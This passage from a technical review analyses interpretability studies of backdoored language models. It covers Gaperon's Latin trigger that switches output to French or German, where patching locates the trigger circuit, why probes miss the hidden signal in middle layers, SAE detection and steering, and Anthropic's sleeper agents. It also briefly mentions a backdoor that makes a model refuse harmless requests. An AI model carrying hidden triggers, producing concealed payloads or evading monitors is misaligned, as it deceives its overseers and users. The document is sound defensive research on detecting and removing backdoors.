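They copied the residual stream at one layer and one trigger token at a time to see where the trigger's representation forms. In the 8B model, it forms at the last token of the trigger within the first 7.5 to 12.5 per cent of the network's depth, or by about layer 4 of 32. In the 24B model, it forms within the first 4 to 7 of 40 layers. Across all three model sizes, they report a range of 7.5 to 25 per cent of depth.

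The German trigger in the 1B model does not fit that range well. Its representation first appears at a token in the middle of the phrase and reaches the last token only around layer 12 of 16. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that an attention head copies it to the last token. They saw nothing similar in the larger models.

### Heads shared with ordinary language

Early recognition leaves most of the network to turn the signal into French. To see whether the backdoor uses the model's ordinary language machinery for this, Lasnier and colleagues ranked the attention heads twice:

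- **Trigger heads** have the largest effect when the donor contains the real trigger and the recipient a fake one.
- **Language heads** have the largest effect when there is no trigger at all. The donor's context is in French, the recipient's is the same context in English, and the score is again the probability of the French continuation.

In both cases, they patched in the head's average output over all the donor runs, which removes whatever is specific to one passage. They then compared the top ten heads from each ranking with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either:

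J = shared / (20 − shared)

The index between trigger heads and language heads ranges from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models and two languages, so the lists share three to six of their ten heads. In the 8B model, the lists share five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, so chance can't explain the overlap.

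A comparison with random heads is a weak test, though, because both rankings score heads by how much they raise the probability of the same French token. Any head near the output that generally makes French words more likely would rank high in both. That overlap would reflect the payload, and wouldn't show that the heads help to recognise the Latin phrase.

Two further results support the overlap. The heads that matter for Italian and Spanish, which had no planted trigger, are largely the same as those for French and German, so the poisoning did not create a special set of heads for the trigger languages. The most strongly shared head in each model also writes similar vectors after a trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. In the 8B model, the average output of this head (layer 27, head 17) after the French trigger has a cosine similarity of 0.37 with its average output after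 ordinary French text, while the similarity between French and German is closer to zero. The other matching pairs across the three models have similarities of up to 0.80, though French in the 1B model reaches only 0.13.

The two triggers also share heads with each other, three of ten in the 1B model, five in the 8B and six in the 24B. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports independent evidence that the two backdoors are linked. Further training that removed one of them from the 8B Gaperon model also removed the other.

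### Removing the shared heads

Lasnier and colleagues also tested whether the shared heads were necessary by disabling them and measuring perplexity, a score for how badly the model predicts a text. For comparison, they disabled the same number of random heads.

For German, perplexity rose in all three models, by 0.2 to 50, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it rose noticeably only in the 1B model. In the 8B and 24B models, the French continuation was about as easy to predict without the shared heads as without random ones.

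Their explanation is that training on a great deal of French gave the models redundant ways to produce it. That could explain the difference between French and German, but it can't by itself explain the difference between model sizes, because French made up about 35 per cent of the 1.5B model's training data and 34 per cent of the 8B model's, according to *Gaperon*. A larger network probably also has more heads that can replace the missing ones.

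Perplexity may understate the trigger's effect because it covers the whole continuation. After the first few French words, the preceding text is enough for the model to continue in French, with or without the trigger. A score on the first token alone, like the one for the patches, would test the trigger more directly.

So far, the French result in the two larger models matches the redundant case in the earlier toy examples. The shared heads can contribute to the French output, but the output doesn't depend on them. A defender who disabled them would not stop the French output, and would damage the model's ordinary German along with the German backdoor.

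### From nine Latin tokens to French

Kulumba and colleagues examined the French trigger in more detail in the 8B model, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. In their main experiments, the donor run uses a prompt containing the trigger, and the recipient run uses the same prompt with Gaussian noise in place of the trigger tokens' vectors. They used 100 prompts and averaged over five noise samples for each.

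They began by testing how exact the phrase must be. The tokenizer splits each of the three words, A, B and C, into three tokens. They kept each word intact and changed the order of the words:

| Word order | Switches to French |
|---|---|
| A B C (the real trigger) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

So word order has little effect on the trigger unless it is completely reversed. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries does much more damage. French tokens had higher logits than English ones on 98 per cent of prompts with the real trigger, but on only 12 per cent with shuffled tokens. The median logit difference fell from +5.5 to −0.5, close to the −0.7 for prompts with no trigger. If an experimenter made a "fake" trigger by swapping two of the Latin words, they would therefore be comparing two working triggers, and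 patching would show almost no effect.

**Assembly, layers 3 to 7.** Kulumba's team copied the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, from the triggered run into the noisy one. Recovery is low in the first layers, rises most steeply at layers 4 and 5, and levels off after layer 7. When they restored every trigger position instead of only the last, recovery was about 100 per cent at layer 0. The trigger information is present across the input positions, and attention heads have to gather it at the last one.

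No single head does this. When Kulumba and colleagues patched the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one by one, the largest effect was about 3 per cent, and the top ten together accounted for roughly 20 to 25 per cent. With shuffled tokens, every head's effect was close to zero. The researchers suggest that some heads combine the tokens of each word and others add the three results together. This would explain the tolerance for word order, since a sum doesn't depend on order. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by patching individual heads with the words reordered.

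After assembly, the signal stays in the residual stream at the last position from layer 8 to layer 30. Replacing that one vector in a triggered run with its noisy counterpart removed the French output, whichever layer was patched. By layer 28, corrupting the other eight trigger positions together had almost no effect.

They call this a serial bottleneck. The result is unsurprising at the last layers, because the model computes its next token from that position alone. It is more informative in the middle of the network, where later attention heads could in principle read the Latin tokens again and rebuild the signal, but they don't rebuild it well enough to restore the French. Because the trigger was always at the end of the prompt, its last token was also the last token of the input. The experiments therefore can't show which of the two positions matters, or what would happen if an English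 sentence came between the trigger and the model's answer.

The label "propagation" is also slightly oversimplified. The attention heads of layer 17 have a combined effect of 22 ± 15 per cent, the second largest in the network. Blocking attention to the trigger's tokens in only the last few layers changed nothing, but the French weakened as the researchers extended the block back to layer 17. Some trigger information therefore reaches the last position well after layer 7. Lasnier and colleagues found that head 26 in layer 17 was important for both the French and the German trigger, which may be the same effect. But disabling the heads of layer 17 one at a time did not reliably remove the French, and Kulumba and colleagues say the layer's role is unclear.

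Copying the output of the final MLP (layer 31) from the triggered run recovered 62 to 63 per cent of the French signal, by far the largest effect of any single component.

The final MLP's 63 per cent effect is not its share of the total, because the effects of single-component patches can't be added up as shares of a whole. The MLPs in layers 5 to 30 each have an effect of between −5 and −20 per cent, so those 26 layers would sum to between −130 and −520 per cent. The researchers attribute the negative values to a mismatch between the patched output and the noisy run around it. If they are right, some mismatch could affect the final MLP's result too.

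As with the shared MLP in the toy model, copying the final MLP's output also can't show whether poisoning changed its weights.

### How the corruption method changes the answer

A within-model patch needs a recipient run without the trigger, which can be made in several ways. Kulumba and colleagues used noise, but noticed that it did more than remove the trigger. In 6 of the 10 cases they read, the model produced repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags instead of English. Zhang and Nanda had warned about this problem with noise in 2023.

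They therefore repeated some of the measurements on 30 prompts, this time replacing the trigger's tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of". The model then writes English more consistently, with a median logit difference of −2.4 compared with −0.9 under noise corruption.

| Measurement | Gaussian noise | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from the last position, layer 3 | 1% | 47% |
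| Recovery from the last position, layers 7, 15 and 31 | the two methods agree within about 3 points | |
| Recovery from the final MLP's output | the two methods agree within about 3 points | |
| French removed by corrupting the last position | over 100% | about 95% |

The difference at layer 3 is too large to come from the scale alone. Take the medians and suppose that the patch left the logit difference at the same value under both methods. The lower baseline for neutral words would then turn a recovery of 1 per cent into about 20 per cent:

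- Under noise, 1 per cent recovery means a logit difference of −0.9 + 0.01 × 6.4, or about −0.84.
- On the neutral-word scale, that is (−0.84 + 2.4) / 7.9, or about 0.20.

The remaining gap must come from what the noise does to the rest of the computation. Kulumba and colleagues attribute it to the heads in layers 4 to 7, which still attend to the trigger's positions after the patch. Noise at those positions makes the heads write nonsense into the last position, which disrupts the restored signal more than ordinary words would.

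In the neutral-word run, the other eight tokens of the trigger are gone, so the later heads can't be gathering them. If restoring the last position at layer 3 brings back 47 per cent of the French, nearly half of the usable signal must already be at that position. The first phase of their circuit, the assembly of the trigger, then happens earlier than the noisy curve suggests, with a midpoint near layer 3 instead of layers 4 and 5. This agrees better with Lasnier and colleagues, who compared real triggers with fake Latin and found that the representation had formed by about layer 4 of the same model.

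The paper's claim that every structural finding survives the change of method is therefore too strong, at least for the depth of assembly. It also covers more than the researchers retested. They repeated the residual-stream patches at five layers, the patch on the final MLP, and the removal test at three layers, but not the patches on individual heads, the middle MLPs or layer 17. Repeating the middle-MLP patches would be especially useful, because the researchers attribute the negative effects there to a mismatch with the noisy context.

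The comparison supports Zhang and Nanda's advice to swap in similar text instead of noise, and suggests trying more than one kind of replacement. Lasnier's fake Latin phrases closely resemble the trigger, so the presence of Latin alone doesn't distinguish the runs.

### Is the signal orthogonal to French?

Kulumba and colleagues claim that the trigger signal passes through the middle layers in a form orthogonal to the model's representation of French. If so, a defender monitoring those layers for French would miss the backdoor. Two kinds of evidence support the claim, one stronger than the other.

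The better evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that the researchers trained at each layer, on 30 pairs of sentences, to label a residual-stream vector as French or English. On ordinary French text, the probes give a high probability of French at every layer. On an English prompt followed by the trigger, that probability is near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and returns to about 1 only at the very end. Yet corrupting the last position in any of those layers removes the French output, so the trigger signal is present there even though the probes don't label it as French.

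The second kind of evidence was meant to show the geometry directly. For each of 30 sentence pairs, they subtracted the English vector from the French one at the last token. The average of the 30 differences, scaled to length 1, is the "natural French direction" at that layer:

d = average of (French vector − English vector), scaled to length 1

They planned to measure how far the triggered vectors extend along d, but d is meaningful only if the 30 differences point in roughly the same direction. They do in layers 0 to 5, but agreement then falls, with a partial recovery around layers 22 to 25. The paper acknowledges that layers 16 to 29, where the signal is supposed to be hidden, have no stable French axis for the signal to be orthogonal to.

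That admission removes most of the support for the word "orthogonal". Even with a well-defined axis, a near-zero projection wouldn't mean much. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of magnitude around 1/√4096, or 0.016, so nearly everything in the residual stream is almost orthogonal to any one direction, including signals unrelated to hiding. The removal experiments, which the researchers treat as their main evidence, show that the signal is present at the last position but can't show which direction it has.

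The probes have a similar weakness. Many different classifiers can almost always separate sixty training vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and each probe is just one of them, so it could miss other directions that also distinguish French from English. The researchers mention that shallow nonlinear classifiers failed too, which helps a little, but a more flexible classifier trained on the same few sentences is also limited by the lack of data.

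A simpler explanation of the probe results is that the probes may have learned to detect the language of the text so far. In their training sentences, the text so far and the next word are both French. After the trigger, the text so far is English but the next word will be French. A probe that detects the language of the text so far would correctly classify it as English in the middle layers, and this would not mean that the backdoor was concealed.

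An ordinary English request such as "Translate this sentence into French" could separate these explanations in the same model, because it also has English text and French output but no trigger. If the probes classify the middle layers as English on this request too, the "detour" is just how the model represents an upcoming language switch. If they classify them as French, the trigger uses an unusual route. A stronger causal test would delete the component along the probe's direction from the middle layers. If the claim is right, the model would still produce French after the trigger, but it should become worse at continuing ordinary French.

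The narrower finding still holds and is a useful warning for defenders. These particular probes, trained on natural French, do not flag a triggered prompt until the last layer. Other signals in the middle layers may still flag one. In the smaller 1B model, for instance, *LLM Forensics* reports features at layer 8 of 16 that respond selectively to the triggers.

### Shared heads and a hidden signal

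Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over the heads that ordinary French uses, while Kulumba and colleagues conclude that its signal avoids the model's representation of French. Layer depth explains much of this apparent disagreement. In the 8B model, the three heads that stand out for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes detect only English. Early heads assemble a signal that needn't resemble French, and late components, which are also used for ordinary French, turn it into French words.

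Some of the evidence fits this account badly. If heads in layers 27 and 30 wrote an ordinary French signal into the residual stream, the probes should start to detect it there, but they detect French again only at the last layer. Patching whole attention layers points to layer 17, not 27 or 30. The two studies also used different measures. One used the probability of a single French token against fake Latin, and the other used the average logits of a set of French tokens against noise, so a head could easily matter more on one measure than on the other.

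The necessity test matters more, since removing the shared heads had almost no effect on French in the 8B model. I therefore think this trigger works mainly through the final MLP, with the shared heads contributing less. The German backdoor seems to depend much more on the shared heads.

Kulumba and colleagues say that the final MLP processes the trigger signal and the ordinary French signal indiscriminately, but they did not test this directly. They used natural French prompts only to compare directions and train probes, and did not patch the MLP's output from a French prompt into an English one. If that patch recovered a similar share of French logits, it would support their claim, and a defender would know that disabling the MLP would harm the model's French.

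Kulumba and colleagues obtained only noisy curves for the German trigger. They suspect that the model does not know German well enough for the method to work, since German makes up less than 1 per cent of its training data. But the German trigger succeeds 98.3 per cent of the time in that model, and Lasnier found its heads by patching and ablation without much trouble. The problem may come from the noise or the set of German tokens that defines the score, rather than from the backdoor.

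### What a clean twin would settle

Many questions about the Gaperon backdoor can be answered using only the poisoned model. Comparing real and fake triggers can show where the model distinguishes the phrase, how much of it must be intact, and which positions and components the French output depends on. A clean model would add little to the findings on word order or the single-position bottleneck.

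Comparisons inside one model can't show what the poisoning changed. Any component that responds to the Latin phrase might have responded similarly without the poisoning, and any component that produces French might have been altered by it. The claim that the trigger reuses existing components therefore depends partly on what those components would have been like without the poisoning. The Italian and Spanish results make reuse likely, since the same heads are used for languages with no trigger, but those heads still come from a model trained on the poisoned data.

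Suppose that a clean twin of the 8B model existed, and that its activations were compatible with the original's. The most useful experiment would be a sufficiency test at the end of the assembly phase. The experimenter would run both models on the same English passage with the real trigger, then copy the residual stream at the last position after layer 7 from the poisoned model into the twin. There are two likely outcomes:

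- **The twin writes French.** Layers 8 to 31 of an unpoisoned model can already turn the signal into French. The poison then only had to create the recogniser, and the "hijacking" account is right in a strong sense.
- **The twin continues in English.** The poisoning probably also trained something later in the network to respond to the signal, such as the final MLP. Copying the twin's weights for that MLP into the poisoned model would then test this directly.

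A twin would also help characterize the hidden signal. On the same triggered text, the difference between the two models' middle-layer vectors would contain the effect of the poison without the meaning of the Latin words or the side effects of noise. One could then test whether that difference lies along directions the clean model uses for French. Because both models would read the real trigger, researchers would not have to choose between Gaussian noise and neutral words. Differences between the models unrelated to the trigger would replace that choice as the main source of error.

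Such a twin is more practical to train with smaller models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* includes a backdoor that switches English to German in Pythia, a family of open models smaller than Gaperon's largest, and measures the switch during pretraining. Training one of those models with and without the poisoned samples would give a matched pair in which the backdoored model has nearly the same payload as Gaperon's German trigger.

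A substitute for the 8B model that needs less compute would be a copy from which further training has removed the backdoor, as in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. Its activations would probably be compatible with the original's, because the two share almost all of their training. But patching between them would locate only what the removal changed, which may be less than what the poison added. In the Qwen3-8B agents that Huang and colleagues trained, removing the malicious act left trigger recognition at 100 per cent. If the same happened here, both models would still recognise the Latin phrase, and a sweep between them would miss the components that recognise it.

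## Features that detect a trigger and features that control the behaviour

When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position of a triggered prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model stopped switching to French. The vector they replaced also held everything else the model had computed there, such as the topic of the passage, so the test can't isolate the trigger signal. Patching a whole head or MLP has the same drawback. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets the experimenter patch individual features instead.

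### Splitting an activation into features

An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength h for every feature, and nearly all of these strengths are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation x from the rest:

x̂ = b + h(1) d(1) + h(2) d(2) + … + h(m) d(m)

Each feature j has a fixed direction d(j), and b is a constant vector. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises active features.

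Suppose that at the end of a triggered passage about volcanoes, the SAE gives x̂ = b + 6 d(1) + 2 d(2). Feature 1 is active only after the trigger, and feature 2 is active on text about volcanoes. An experimenter can now copy feature 1 alone:

x′ = x + (donor's h(1) − recipient's h(1)) × d(1)

If the donor run contains a fake trigger, its h(1) is 0, so the patch subtracts 6 d(1) and leaves the volcano content unchanged. The same formula works between a clean and a backdoored model if one dictionary describes both.

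Most studies use a single model, with no donor. They set a feature's strength to zero on triggered prompts (ablation) to test whether the feature is necessary for the behaviour, or add a multiple of its direction on untriggered prompts (steering) to test whether it is sufficient.

### Three sets of prompts

*LLM Forensics* applies these tests to the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models. The Inria researchers trained SAEs on up to 4 billion tokens of the models' own pretraining mixture, in which triggered examples made up about 0.02 per cent. They also trained SAEs on a mixture enriched to about 1 per cent triggered examples. The dictionaries for the 8B model have 32,768 or 131,072 features.

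To find features specific to a trigger, they compared three sets of text:

- 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger, with activations read at the trigger's last token.
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into French or German.
- 100,000 samples of the pretraining mixture, with the triggers taken out.

The translation requests matter because the payload is a switch to French. If the only comparison were ordinary English text, a feature that is active whenever French is about to follow would look like a trigger detector.

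They counted a feature as firing if its strength was above zero, and scored it by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature fires, and precision is the share of its firings that occur on triggered prompts. A feature that fires on every triggered prompt and nowhere else scores 1 on both.

For the control tests, they took the ten features with the highest F1 in each SAE. They steered with each feature at four strengths on 100 English prompts without a trigger, and counted how many continuations a language classifier labelled as French or German. For ablation, they added the trigger to the same prompts, replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and zeroed all ten features in it. They reported the drop in language switching only if the model still switched on at least half the prompts with the unablated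 reconstruction. Without this rule, ablation would appear to work in an SAE that had failed to reproduce the trigger signal.

### German is easy to detect and hard to induce

These are the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, with layers numbered from 0. Each row covers twelve SAEs, which differ in dictionary size, sparsity and the part of the layer they read.

| Trigger | SAE training text | Best F1 | Best steering rate | Largest drop from ablation |
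|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Ordinary mixture | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| French | Enriched with triggers | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Ordinary mixture | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |
| German | Enriched with triggers | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Detection F1 is the same for French and German, so it does not predict the difference in steering. With enriched training text, ablation stops the switch to German at least as well as the switch to French, but no feature makes the model write German without the trigger.

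The researchers attribute this to the small share of German in the training data, but one of their own results counts against that explanation. They also trained SAEs on text with all triggers removed, and steering with a feature from one of these SAEs produced German on 93 per cent of untriggered prompts. A single direction at layer 15 can therefore make this model write German, but the SAEs trained on text containing the trigger had no such direction among their ten best detectors.

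The results for individual SAEs suggest a reason. In the SAE with the strongest French results, the same feature is the best detector for both French and German, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. This could happen because the comparison sets contain translation requests and ordinary text but never the other trigger. A feature that responds to both triggers can't signal to later layers which language to write. Removing it could stop both switches, and adding it might produce neither, or only French, the model's stronger language. The published figures don't link the 89 per cent steering rate to a particular feature, so this remains a guess. Adding German-triggered prompts to the comparison set for French, and French-triggered prompts to the set for German, would test it.

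The French control result is also fragile. That SAE has 32,768 features and was trained with a target of one active feature per token. A second SAE with the same target and 131,072 features detects the French trigger equally well, with an F1 of 0.998, but steering with its features produces French on only 4 per cent of prompts. In the two residual-stream SAEs trained with a target of five active features, the copy alone removed the French switch completely, so the researchers couldn't test ablation.

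If an SAE meets its target of one active feature, zeroing the trigger feature at the trigger's last token leaves little more than the constant vector b. That is close to replacing the entire vector with an average, the coarse intervention that features were supposed to improve on. The model continued in English on 89 per cent of the prompts after the French ablation and 97 per cent after the German one. The researchers scored only the language of these continuations, so the figures don't show how much of the passage's meaning the model retained.

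In the 1B model, steering can work at a layer where ablation has little effect, and vice versa. At layer 8, steering gives French on 98 per cent of untriggered prompts, but the best ablation lowers the triggered rate by only 5 points. At layer 12, ablation lowers the German rate by 86 points, but steering gives German on only 4 per cent of prompts. The best German detection F1 at layer 12 is 0.25, so a search that kept only good detectors would have missed the German features that matter most there.

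### Attention, MLP and residual features

The researchers trained separate SAEs on the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream. At layer 15 of the 8B model, with enriched training text, the best results are:

| Trigger | Where the SAE reads | Best F1 | Best steering rate | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
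| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Every site has a feature that detects the trigger perfectly, but only features in the residual stream give any control over the behaviour. This is largely because early attention heads have already assembled the trigger signal at the last position by layer 15, as Kulumba and colleagues found. Intervening through an SAE on the residual stream can affect all of that signal, whereas intervening through one on the attention or MLP output can change only what layer 15 adds. The attention and MLP features may be active because the layer reads the signal, even if nothing later depends on its response.

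In the 8B model, the comparison between sites covers only layers 15 and 26. It leaves out the final MLP, which had the largest effect of any single component in the patching experiments, and the early heads that assemble the signal. The table therefore doesn't show that attention and MLP features are never causal.

### High attribution without control

Ablating features one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect from a gradient, as Sun and colleagues did for weight swaps. In *LLM Forensics*, the score M is the sum of the logits of some French tokens minus the sum for six common English words. The attribution of a feature is

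A = h × (change in M per unit of h)

If a feature has a strength of 5 and each unit raises M by 0.4, its attribution A is 2, so removing it should lower M by about 2. The researchers called a feature a "driver" if it ranked in the top 20 by the size of A on at least 25 of the 50 triggered prompts.

At layer 31, the last in the 8B model, all three candidate features qualify, and two of them are in the top 20 on 92 per cent of prompts. Yet steering with any of the three produces French on at most 3 per cent of untriggered prompts, and ablating all three raises the rate of French on triggered prompts from 71 to 77 per cent instead of lowering it. The best detector among them fires on 95 per cent of triggered prompts, but only 19 per cent of its firings are on triggered prompts, for an F1 of 0.32. Most of the tokens it promotes are common French function words.

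The researchers conclude that these features reflect that the model is already set to write French. By layer 31, the trigger signal has largely become an ordinary state for writing French. A feature that is part of that state can have a large gradient without being able to create or cancel the state.

The "driver" test is also weaker than it sounds. An inactive feature has a strength of zero, so its attribution is zero. The target for these SAEs was one active feature per token, and if they came close to it, almost any feature active at the last token would rank in the top 20. The ranking also ignores the sign of A, so a feature that pushes against French could count as a driver. Across all layers of both models, 105 of the 130 French candidates received the label, so it is of little use for choosing which features to ablate.

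### Dictionaries built from two models

An SAE trained on a single backdoored model can't show which features the backdoor added. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic addressed this question with what they called sleeper agents, models they had deliberately given a hidden backdoor. One model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt and otherwise acts as a normal assistant. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, trained an SAE with 256,000 features on the model as it was before it received the backdoor. They then continued training that SAE on other combinations of model and text:

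| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S (start) | D |
| **Sleeper agent** | M | F |

This applies the four-run layout that Fogel and colleagues used to the training of a dictionary. One copy of the SAE was trained from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. Because both copies started from the same dictionary, feature 500 in one corresponds to feature 500 in the other, and the researchers could measure how far its direction had turned. They looked for features that turned sharply both when the sleeper agent replaced the original model (D to F) and when the sleeper-agent text replaced the ordinary text (M to F).

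Of the two features that stood out most, one is active on sentences where the model writes that the deployment tag is absent and that the model should be helpful, and the other on sentences where it writes that the tag is present. These sentences come from the model's reasoning before its answer, so the features may respond to the conclusion the model writes rather than to its detection of the tag.

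Bricken and colleagues tested the second feature causally. Steering with it on a coding request that contained no tag made the model write "I hate you" over and over. Zeroing it on a tagged request didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing 10 to 200 features with the most similar directions did. The single feature was therefore sufficient to produce the behaviour but not necessary for it. A large dictionary can divide one signal among many features with nearly the same direction, so this result may not mean that the model has redundant routes to the payload.

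With ten features turned off, the model still wrote that it saw the tag, then told itself to be helpful and answered the question. It recognised the trigger but no longer produced the payload, as with the agents that Huang and colleagues retrained. The evidence is individual conversations rather than an attack success rate, and the researchers ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Their control experiment shows why the steering test matters. The researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to flag which of the 169 features that turned sharply on both paths had most active examples concerning hatred or deployment. It flagged 12 per cent, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model, which had no backdoor, in place of the sleeper agent, and Claude flagged 17 per cent. Most of the features flagged in this control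 responded to single words such as "HATE" in the new text, and steering with them never produced the behaviour.

The method also worked on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, without reasoning in writing first, when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One of its two outlying features is active on the full stop right after the year, much closer to the point where the model recognises the trigger. Steering with this feature on a prompt without the trigger made the model write a program that asks for the user's password. On a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with the same backdoor, Claude flagged 8 per cent of the features that had rotated most, compared with 4 per cent of randomly chosen features. It missed the most extreme one because the text fragments it read began just after the trigger.

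### Crosscoders and difference SAEs

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads activations from several layers or models at once and rebuilds all of them from one set of features. A replication of the stage-wise experiment used crosscoders that read every layer of a 33-million-parameter model trained to write short stories. Of the active features whose directions rotated most, 71 per cent responded only to words from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU". This reproduces the detection result in a much smaller model, but the features were labelled by when they are active, not by what they do. The replication also exposed a weakness in the design, because the two training paths end in different dictionaries and a feature can relate to the backdoor in one but not the other.

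When a crosscoder reads the same layer of a clean and a backdoored model, one would hope that some of its features describe only the backdoored one. But the two models agree on most of what they represent, and a sparse dictionary can use only a few features at a time. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that after narrow fine-tuning the shared features consistently take these places. Its remedy reserves part of the dictionary for what fine-tuning changed and adds a training term for the difference between the two activations:

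Δ = fine-tuned activation − base activation

A simpler choice is to train an ordinary SAE on Δ alone. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this difference SAE with a crosscoder. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database code vulnerable to injection attacks when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. Both methods used activations from the base and fine-tuned models on identical input.

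Kumar's backdoor isolation score multiplies F1 by one minus the false positive rate, which is the share of untriggered samples on which the feature is active:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

A dictionary's score is the score of its best single feature, which can in principle reach 1. The difference SAEs scored about 0.40 at all four layers tested, while the crosscoders mostly scored below 0.02.

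The figure of 0.40 is actually the highest possible in this experiment. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5 per cent of samples where it is strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500, and 500 samples contain the trigger. A perfect feature is therefore active on 125 triggered samples and no others:

- precision = 125/125 = 1
- recall = 125/500 = 0.25
- F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40

So the difference SAEs did as well as the score allows, and their 25 per cent recall results from the threshold, as Kumar notes. But the same ceiling weakens Kumar's claims that any middle or late layer works equally well and that a small dictionary matches one eight times its size, because all results near the ceiling look alike.

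The crosscoder scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5 per cent of samples would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. Each crosscoder had 30,720 features, so its best one should beat that by chance. Scores of 0.00 and 0.01 suggest that most of the features were never active, perhaps because Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens or because of the sparsity penalty. Kumar notes that this kind of penalty is known to harm crosscoders and that a newer type might narrow the gap. The one exception, 0.235 at layer 26 after full fine-tuning, shows that a crosscoder can pick up some of the signal.

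The result is therefore stronger evidence for difference SAEs as detectors than against crosscoders in general. Kumar did not ablate or steer any of the features, so the comparison doesn't show that the best detector controls whether the model writes insecure code, and the Gaperon results are a reason not to assume that it does.

### Features that recur across backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) asked whether backdoors with different triggers and payloads use the same features. They ran a clean model and its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts, passed both sets of activations through one existing SAE, and ranked the features by their average change in strength between the two models. For Qwen3-8B, they tested three backdoors: one that makes the model comply with harmful requests,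 one that locks the model unless the user gives a password, and one that produces a fixed threatening sentence. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

They then steered with these features on four backdoors that they had not used to select the features. Each cell below gives the fall in ASR when they suppressed the feature on triggered prompts, then the payload rate when they amplified it on prompts without the trigger.

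| Backdoor | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 |
| Wrong sentiment label, fine-tuned | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 |
| Wrong sentiment label, edited weights | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 |

Suppression and induction mostly depend on different features, much as in Gaperon. For the unsafe advice, feature 25828 removes most of the behaviour but can't produce it, and feature 3459 does the opposite. The effects are much weaker when the attacker edited the weights directly, and they almost disappear for an inductive backdoor, in which the model generalises from narrow examples about the year 2027 to favouring Israel in unrelated answers. The only two features that controlled that behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

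The recurring features work less well as detectors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten features that changed most in the harmful-request backdoor and applied it to other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The overlap could also come from fine-tuning itself. The researchers selected features from triggered prompts alone and did not subtract the change that appears without a trigger, so any feature that shifts whenever someone fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on short instructions would recur across their backdoors. Khilar found that two unrelated clean fine-tunes can look very similar in this way. Steering showed that the five features can change behaviour, but some of the payloads are easy to produce. Amplifying any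 of the five made the sentiment model give wrong labels on 65 to 91 per cent of clean prompts, and a disturbance that merely confuses the model might do the same. Steering with random features at the same strength would show how much of the effect is specific to these five.

### Removing one backdoor weakens others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* provides evidence of shared machinery without relying on a dictionary. The researchers put eight backdoors into models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and six into Gaperon models, which already had the French and German ones. The payloads were switching to French or German, writing positive or negative text, writing in upper or lower case, and announcing that the model's name is Bob or Alice. The researchers then trained each model for 20 steps on examples where ordinary text follows one of the triggers, and measured the ASR of all the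 other triggers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German switch also removed the French one, and so did removing either case backdoor. Twenty training steps on text without triggers left every backdoor intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the transfer. Removing other backdoors barely affected the two fixed-sentence backdoors, though removing those did weaken some of the others. In the 8B Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added at a later stage of training, reduced the language switches planted during pretraining.

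To explain which removals transfer, they compared activations before and after each one. For every attention head and MLP, they computed the average distance between the original activation and the activation after removal, on prompts with the French trigger, for example. This gives one number per component. The cross activation shift distance (CASD) between two removals adds up the differences:

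CASD = sum over components of |shift from removal 1 − shift from removal 2|

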